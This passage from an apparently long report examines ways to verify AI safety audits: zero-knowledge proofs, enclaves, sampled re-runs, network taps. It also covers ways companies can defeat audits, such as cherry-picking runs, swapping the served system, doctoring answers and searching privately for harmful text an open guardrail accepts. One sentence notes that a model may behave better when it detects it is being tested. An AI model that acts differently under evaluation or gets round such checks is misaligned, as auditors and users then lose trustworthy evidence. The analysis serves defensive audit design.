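A 2024 system needed about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, and a year later zkGPT did it in 22 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to what the auditor needs, because it proves that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed value on test texts that the auditor chooses. The architecture and the test texts are public, and only the weights stay secret.

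The table gives the times the developers reported. They used different hardware and security settings, so the times are useful for judging the general scale but not for ranking.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One run of the model | 21.8 s on a processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | A whole answer | 86 tokens a minute on a processor |
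| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s on one GPU |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | One step of fine-tuning | About 250 s on one GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | The main operations in a test on 512 tokens | 131 s on one GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | An answer | 53 tokens a second on one GPU |

Checking a proof usually takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

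If each prompt and its answer needed one zkLLM proof, the chatbot test would take 1,000 × 803 seconds, or about nine days on one GPU. A company with 100 GPUs could finish in a little over two hours. A test of this size is therefore already feasible for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the obstacle is that leading models are far larger.

If accurate, the figures in the last row of the table would change that conclusion. Attestable, a startup that announced its system in August, reports a speed at which proving the chatbot's 200,000 tokens would take about an hour. noze points out that the company has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its claims about security. The figures also leave out how much memory the prover needs.

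In their own tests, Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They quote a slowdown of about 1,000 times for VeriLoRA, but measured 5,000 to 11,100 times with a seven-billion-parameter model.

A lack of memory can make a proof impossible. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but it fit on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve used 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory to prove 1,024 tokens with a 270-million-parameter model, and it failed on a seven-billion-parameter model in every configuration the researchers tried.

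Most of these systems also run the proof on a slightly different model from the one in use. GPUs calculate with rounded decimals, but proofs need exact integers, so the developers first convert the model. The auditor has to ask how closely the converted model behaves like the original, as with a model that the company has shrunk to fit an enclave.

#### Proofs about training

Proofs can also cover how the company made the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a 2024 scheme in which the company commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later request a calculation, such as a search for copyrighted text, and get the result with a proof that it is correct.

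Such proofs hide the data and the weights but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret, but the public program that checks the proof essentially contains it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that would keep the recipe private and work for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A later version bears the more cautious title *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. The design avoids proving the whole run:

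1. Before training, the company commits to the recipe, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the company's software hashes some of the numbers passing through each layer and publishes the hashes. Devices on the network cables independently hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a training step and some entries at random, after the company can no longer change the published hashes.
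4. The company repeats that step on its GPUs and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed recipe and match the earlier hashes.

If a share f of the entries is wrong and the auditor checks k entries at random, the chance of catching at least one wrong entry is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the problem. If one entry in a million is wrong, the same check finds an error less than 0.5% of the time. The auditor also has to check a step where the company cheated. A company that cheats in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of escaping a check of 100 random steps, but less than a 1% chance with 500.

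Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Earlier estimates for proving training were about 100,000 times higher. The new estimate combines small-scale measurements with projections, and it leaves out the extra cost when the company splits single layers across several GPUs. Nobody has built the full system, and the researchers think a working prototype is about 36 months away.

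They consider a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's weights, the riskiest step because nobody has demonstrated one for even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof of the GPU's own rounded arithmetic, since the same paper describes VeriLoRA, which proves backpropagation for far larger models after converting their numbers.

### Re-running a sample

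An auditor can get much of the benefit of a full check by repeating a small part of the test. The company first commits to all 1,000 answers, for example with the root of a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks some prompts at random, and somebody runs them again with the same weights, settings and seeds. If the company knew the sample before committing, it could report honest answers for just those prompts.

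If the company altered only one answer, the chance of catching it equals the share of answers that the auditor checks. The chance of catching at least one rises quickly as the company alters more answers.

| Share of the 1,000 answers checked | 1 answer altered | 10 altered | 45 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 answers) | 1% | 10% | 37% |
| 5% (50 answers) | 5% | 40% | 91% |
| 10% (100 answers) | 10% | 65% | 99% |
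| 50% (500 answers) | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

In the last column, the company turned 61 harmful answers into 16, and checking 50 answers would very probably expose it. Checking only 50 answers would also save time with zero-knowledge proofs. Proving them with zkLLM would take about 11 hours on one GPU, compared with nine days for the full set.

The auditor may not need a high chance of detecting cheating to deter it. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for an opponent who wants to avoid exposure. Under this rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a better score is worth $10 million to the company and a scandal would cost it $100 million, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough. By that rule, a 1% sample would deter a company from altering 45 answers but might not deter it from altering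 ten.

#### Who repeats the test

If the model is public, the auditor can download it and repeat the sample itself, but a secret model has to be checked somewhere that keeps it secret. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records intermediate values during fine-tuning and later repeats random pieces of the computation inside an enclave. The system added 11–36% to training time and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, required 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. It uses enclaves much less than running all the fine-tuning inside one would, but the auditor still has to trust the hardware that repeats the pieces.

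Alternatively, the company could have several independent providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee narrows the disagreement to a single operation and recomputes only that. One honest provider is enough to expose a false result, but every provider gets a copy of the model, which a company that refused to give the auditor its weights is unlikely to accept.

#### Getting the same answer twice

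Re-running works best if an honest run always gives the same output, which GPUs don't guarantee. Computers round decimals, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

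The auditor could accept answers that only roughly match, but this lets a dishonest company make small changes. Forcing the GPU to work in a fixed order is better. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6–8.2% when training a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The overhead is much higher for some ways of splitting a model across GPUs, because the existing settings for repeatable results slow communication between the chips by 64–89%.

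Even then, a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya mentions that a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or a bug in the checking software could also cause one. A company can therefore blame every mismatch on a malfunction, while an auditor that treats every malfunction as fraud will soon lose the company's cooperation. Before the audit starts, the two sides should measure how often honest runs fail to match and agree on what to do after a mismatch.

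### Watching the network

All the methods so far take their evidence from the company's own machines. A network tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic without changing it, so it gives the auditor an independent record of which prompts and answers went in and out. Cankaya's design uses taps to avoid depending on any chip that both sides would have to trust. It separates the device that records evidence from the computers that examine it:

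1. Simple taps that run no software hash everything that passes between the company's servers.
2. The auditor receives only the signed hashes. The company keeps the messages themselves.
3. The auditor picks some hashes at random.
4. The company puts the matching messages into a separate set of computers at its own site, which have no connection to the outside.
5. Those computers repeat the work and report a result in a form that both sides agreed on, such as whether the approved model produced the answer.

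Only the tap has to be trustworthy at every moment. It does little more than hash, so it has far fewer places for a flaw than a whole confidential virtual machine. Several processors from different suppliers can compute the same hashes and compare them. The company receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they aren't leaking its secrets. The computers that repeat the work are more complicated. To keep them safe, Cankaya relies on giving them no outside connection, repeating calculations and keeping outputs very short.

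Taps can't detect traffic between GPUs inside one server, or a machine that the company never connected to a monitored cable. Gloria Z raises a similar problem for enclaves, since a valid report from one virtual machine does not reveal a second one on the same hardware. The design therefore still includes guards, inspections and repeatable outputs.

The system is still being designed, and Cankaya's goal is for it to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who also use taps, list an open-hardware tap fast enough for a training cluster among their unsolved problems. For an ordinary commercial audit, a rented server at a neutral host is much simpler. Taps make more sense between governments that would not trust each other's chips or cloud providers.

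| Method | What the auditor must trust | Cost | What stays secret | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the company's machine | The chip makers, and the company not to attack its own hardware | About 7% more time for the largest model; up to a third more in other tests | The model and the questions | 744 billion parameters |
| Enclave at a neutral host | The chip makers and the host | The same, plus rent | The model and the questions, if the host is honest | No larger than above |
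| Enclaves from several makers | At least one maker | One full run for each maker | Less safe, because one broken enclave is enough for a leak | Proposal only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | The mathematics and the proof software | Hundreds of times the work of running the model, in most measurements | The weights, but not the questions | 13 billion parameters, or 31 billion by Attestable's figures |
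| Sampled proofs of training | The mathematics, the proof software and the taps | An estimated 2–10% of the training budget | The weights, data and recipe | Not yet built |
| Re-running a sample | Whoever repeats the work, and their machine | The share repeated, plus the cost of repeatable outputs | Depends on where the sample runs | At least 14 billion parameters, in an enclave |
| Network taps with separate checking | The guards, and at least one honest supplier of taps and checking computers | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's price | The model and messages, since only hashes and short results leave the site | Not yet built |

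## What a genuine report leaves unproved

If the first five premises hold, the company tested the agreed files and built its software from the reviewed source code, sound hardware signed the score, and the evidence reached the auditor unaltered. The auditor can then be confident that a particular system once gave 16 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. The sixth premise, that the score is relevant to the system people use, can still fail in several ways, and better hardware alone does little to prevent most of them.

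### Choosing the best of several genuine results

Suppose the chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 2.5%. The company runs the agreed audit 20 times, each on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts from the same source. A run produces 25 harmful answers on average, but chance typically moves the count by about five in either direction (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.025 × 0.975), or 4.9). The lowest of 20 such counts is usually about 16, so the company can send the auditor a report of about 1.6% and delete the other 19. All 20 reports are genuine, and each would pass every check the auditor makes. A nonce doesn't prevent this if the company can use the same one for all 20 runs.

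If the true rate of harmful answers is 2.5%, a single run gives 16 or fewer only about 3.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is about 52%. Statisticians usually accept a result as evidence against a rate if it would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate. One honest run with 16 harmful answers meets this standard. If the company hid even one run, by making two and reporting the better one, the chance of a result this low would rise to 7.1%, and the result would no longer meet the standard.

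Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models from people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test unreleased models in private and choose which ratings to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. This is the case that Trask and colleagues cite.

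Singh and colleagues then tried the method by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, so a company can climb several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants, but its results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

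Outsiders usually can't find out how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts it would take before luck could explain a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical variants tend to get similar scores, so picking the best one gains less from luck. In their scenarios, a company that picks the best of 27 related variants needs as big a lead as one that picks the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

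This similarity is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen compared five versions of one model and found that they mostly got the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.90. But their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46, because a small maths test caused 91% of the chance variation in the scores. In the chatbot example, the 20 runs use different prompts and are independent, so choosing the best one has its full effect. Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases where one model ranked just above another on a different leaderboard. In 391, the lead was too small to be convincing even if there were no hidden attempts.

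### Allowing only one run

The best remedy is to fix the run in advance and make every attempt visible:

1. The company commits to the model, the settings and the test program.
2. The auditor gives the run a number and sends it with the prompts, or with a seed that selects them.
3. The test program records the start of the run in a transparency log before it loads the first prompt.
4. The program includes the run number and the log entry in the record that the hardware signs.
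5. The auditor asks for an explanation of every start that has no result.

The company can still test 20 variants in private before step 1. If it picks the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck. The luck doesn't carry over to fresh prompts, so the auditor's score is fair.

The auditor has to issue the run numbers itself, because a counter kept only in an enclave's memory can start again from 1 after a restart. The two sides also have to agree on what happens after a crash, or the company could deliberately stop a run that seems to be going badly. A simple rule is that a restarted run has to use the same prompts and seeds.

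If the company has already run 20 audits, it should publish them all, because together they are much better evidence than any single run. The overall rate across their 20,000 answers would probably be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true 2.5%.

With Imamura's certificates for secret source code, specifying the checks in advance is enough if a check always gives the same result for the same code. A chatbot's score varies from run to run, so the auditor must also limit the number of runs.

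Some researchers already impose such rules on themselves. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines published claims that shrinking a model barely harms it. The researchers fixed the analysis plan on 15 July 2026, before they calculated whether the evidence supported each claim. Any later change needs a dated note stating whether they had seen results when they decided on it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests that includes reporting commitments made before the test and a log of what actually ran. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

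### Showing that nothing else happened

A signed report can prove that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. The 19 deleted audits are one example. Or suppose the company promises never to train its models on customers' conversations. It trains a model in an enclave, and the hardware signs a record that lists only approved data. The company could still use ordinary machines to train a second model on the conversations, and the signed record would remain valid.

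The evidence can support a claim that something didn't happen inside an enclave, where the auditor knows all the software. If no program there can use the network, the auditor's prompts didn't leave over it. To support such a claim about the rest of the company, the auditor needs much wider access, including a list of all the machines, records of what they did and interviews with the staff. If the company owns 10,000 GPUs and its records account for 8,500, the auditor can ask what the other 1,500 were doing.

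The auditor also has to come back, because the company could disconnect a check from its real systems after the audit. If the company bypasses the check in one week out of ten, a single surprise visit has a 10% chance of falling in such a week, and with 12 random visits there is a 72% chance that at least one does.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and what an auditor could still miss at each.

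| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks with an interface and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Undisclosed systems and training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with a partial view of the models' internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
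| 3. High | Years, with a full view of the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs if the computing records are good enough | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware attestation | Small hidden training runs, selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion |

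At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picking without special hardware. Finding hidden training runs requires the third or fourth level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought neither was feasible yet. They guessed that the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Hardware attestation belongs to the fourth level, but even at that level they combine it with inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

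### The audited system and the one people use

A company could also run a perfect audit of one chatbot and offer the public another. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena does not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard is the version the public can use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by independent scientists working with Meta. Critics objected that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

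Comparing the hashes of the weights is not enough to rule out changes to the rest of the system. The software sends the chatbot's standing instructions to the model as text, along with the user's question. If the company deletes a sentence from them, such as one about refusing to help with weapons, the chatbot may behave quite differently, but the hash of the weights stays the same. Changes to the filters, or to the rules that choose which model answers, may also alter the chatbot's behavior without changing the hash.

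Suppose a customer could see the hashes behind an answer from next March and compare them with those in the audit. With invented values, they might look like this:

| Part of the system | Hash in the audit | Hash behind the answer in March |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c4d… | 9c4d… |
| Standing instructions | 6b02… | e7f1… |
| Filter and its threshold | 40d8… | 40d8… |
| Routing rules | 11ce… | 83a5… |

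Even if the weights match, the company may have changed the model's instructions and the routing rules. The new rules might send other customers' questions to a cheaper model that nobody audited.

Customers could make this comparison only if the company ran its public service in enclaves and had the hardware sign evidence for every answer. The last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design does this for the model's hash, and an auditor should ask for the other three hashes as well. The customer's app could make the comparison automatically. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not whether the change did any harm.

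Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that produces a fresh attestation report for each answer. The report shows that a safety filter, which they call a guardrail, was in use when an AI agent wrote the answer. They ran it in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves:

- Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5.
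- Filtering and writing the answers took 25–38% longer in the enclave. The paper gives an average of 34%, but the four figures in its table average 30%.
- The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a typical one without an enclave. This is 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

The price difference is only about $1,600 a year. The enclave ran a small program that sent its requests to language models elsewhere. A company that runs its own large model would need confidential GPUs for its whole service, which would cost far more in total.

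A cheaper option is to let audit results expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The chatbot's report could list the four hashes and lapse when any of them changes. The company would need a new test after every update, but a test of 1,000 prompts takes only about 17 minutes on one GPU.

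### Checking the public service from outside

If the company doesn't serve the public from enclaves, the auditor can question the public chatbot and compare its answers with those of the audited system. Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, compares methods for recognising a model by its answers. A simple method that uses questions the original model gets wrong performed as well as or better than nearly all the others. It works because two models that make the same mistakes are probably related.

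With 100 questions, this method recognised all copies that had only been compressed or fine-tuned. Developers designed such methods to catch people who steal models, and a thief may well fine-tune the stolen copy. An auditor needs to detect fine-tuning because it can remove a model's safeguards, and a method that still recognises the fine-tuned version as the same model would miss that change. Godinot also notes that each method has to be tuned on the changes expected, so it offers no guarantee against others. The experiments used image classifiers, and it's not clear how well the results apply to chatbots.

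The company may also recognise the auditor's questions and answer them differently from other users' questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* examines how much of this an auditor can detect if it already knows some of the right answers, using audits of demographic parity, which compares decision rates between two groups.

In a simplified example, a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applications, 500 from each of two groups, and approves one group 10 percentage points more often. The auditor privately knows which decisions are right. Since the best known models get about 200 of the 1,000 wrong, the auditor will suspect manipulation only if the bank gets more than 200 wrong. The bank's real model gets 150 wrong, so the bank can add 50 errors without raising suspicion. It closes the gap by changing 50 rejections in the disadvantaged group to approvals, which raises that group's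 approval rate by 10 points. If the task were easier, and the limit were 90 errors and the bank's model made 80, the bank could change only 10 decisions and hide 2 points of the gap.

The researchers found the same pattern with real data. They used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. A dishonest company could usually hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the number of samples from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in one of the four cases shown, predicting smiles, because that task is easy and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness.

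The auditor must also keep its knowledge private. The researchers proved that if the company knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible, it can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair. Godinot, who also worked on that study, concludes in the thesis that auditors need access to data to resist manipulation, but that data access alone is not enough.

The study calls its ideal case, in which the auditor has the company's own unaltered answers for comparison, unrealistic. A test in an enclave could provide such answers for the audited system. The auditor could then send questions to the public chatbot through ordinary customer accounts and compare the rates of harmful answers. The company can't doctor its answers to these questions if it can't tell them from customers' questions.

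Comparing two systems' rates of harmful answers takes many questions when such answers are rare. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1.6% rate from a 2.5% one at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 3,900 answers from each system.

### A genuine score on a poor test

A bad test can still produce sound evidence that it was run. When Jin and colleagues tested their filters, the one for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. At that rate, if the chatbot wrote 61 harmful answers, the filter would let about 28 through, each with valid evidence that the filter had been used.

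The filter's own language model also ran outside the enclave, on another company's servers. The hardware therefore proved only that the program had sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard. Customers have to trust that the service ran the right model.

A dishonest developer can get around the filter while the evidence stays valid. The filter has to be open source so that customers can check its hash, but this also lets the developer search privately for harmful text that it accepts. The developer's agent and its instructions stay secret, and the hardware doesn't hash them. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers false advice while presenting a valid proof. They recommend that customers demand filters that experts consider best practice, and warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

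Jin and colleagues ran 210 simulated attacks that changed the filter's code, the report or the answer, and the checks caught every one. None of the attacks used harmful text written to get past the filter.

A model can also do well on the test and badly on other examples of the same kind. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a company can arrange this if it sees the test data before it commits to a model. It invents training data that produces such a model, then trains honestly on that data, so even a cryptographic proof of the training is valid. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99% accuracy got less than 30% on new examples. Standard statistical tests didn't detect the manipulation of the training data.

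Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes that certify models with cryptographic proofs. Three were vulnerable to this attack. Three more gave too little detail for a firm verdict, but would be vulnerable with the public test data that their papers suggest. To prevent the attack, the test data must be independent of the model and its training data. The company therefore has to commit to its model before the test, and the auditor needs fresh data if the company has seen much of the old set. An enclave can hide the prompts from the company, so the auditor can reuse them.

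A test can use independent data and still be too narrow. A list of 1,000 prompts in English shows little about how a chatbot behaves in Polish or after a two-hour conversation. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that a certificate proves only that a formal condition holds, and that somebody still has to judge whether the condition reflects what safety, the law or ethics requires.

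### False comfort, or time for harder questions

Researchers disagree about whether certificates will make audits better or worse. Luck and colleagues warn that guarantees that apply only to the audit can create a "false sense of security". Brundage and colleagues worry more generally that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. A company will prefer to certify whatever is easiest. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users of AI agents to rely on the community's opinion of a filter rather than judge its quality themselves.

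Others hope that certificates will save auditors work. Godinot points out that auditors now have to design and pay for tests that resist manipulation, while the company carries on as usual. If regulators made companies certify high-risk systems, the companies would bear more of the cost, and users could check that they were getting the certified model. Godinot had cryptographic proofs in mind, which still take too much computation for this, but enclaves could serve the same purpose sooner. Auditors who no longer have to wonder whether somebody typed in the score by hand can spend more time on whether the test measured the right things.

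Trask and colleagues would eventually like evidence from enclaves to be as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for encrypted connections. Encryption made it much harder to spy on people's web traffic, but fraudulent websites can use it too. Google removed the padlock from Chrome in 2023 because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy.

Vague certificates will probably mislead people. Someone who reads "Passed an independent safety audit" may assume far more than a test of 1,000 prompts can show. A more careful certificate would give the number of harmful answers, the subjects and languages of the prompts, the number of runs the company started, and the date or change after which it is no longer valid. Companies have little reason to choose the longer version, so auditors or regulators would have to insist on it.

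There is little sign so far that certificates save auditors time. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck in tests like theirs is coordinating legal agreements and code review. This may improve once companies and auditors have standard contracts and can reuse reviewed code. Godinot leaves open which properties are easy to certify and which need an auditor's judgement. The share of harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts is a good candidate for a certificate, but someone still has to choose the prompts.
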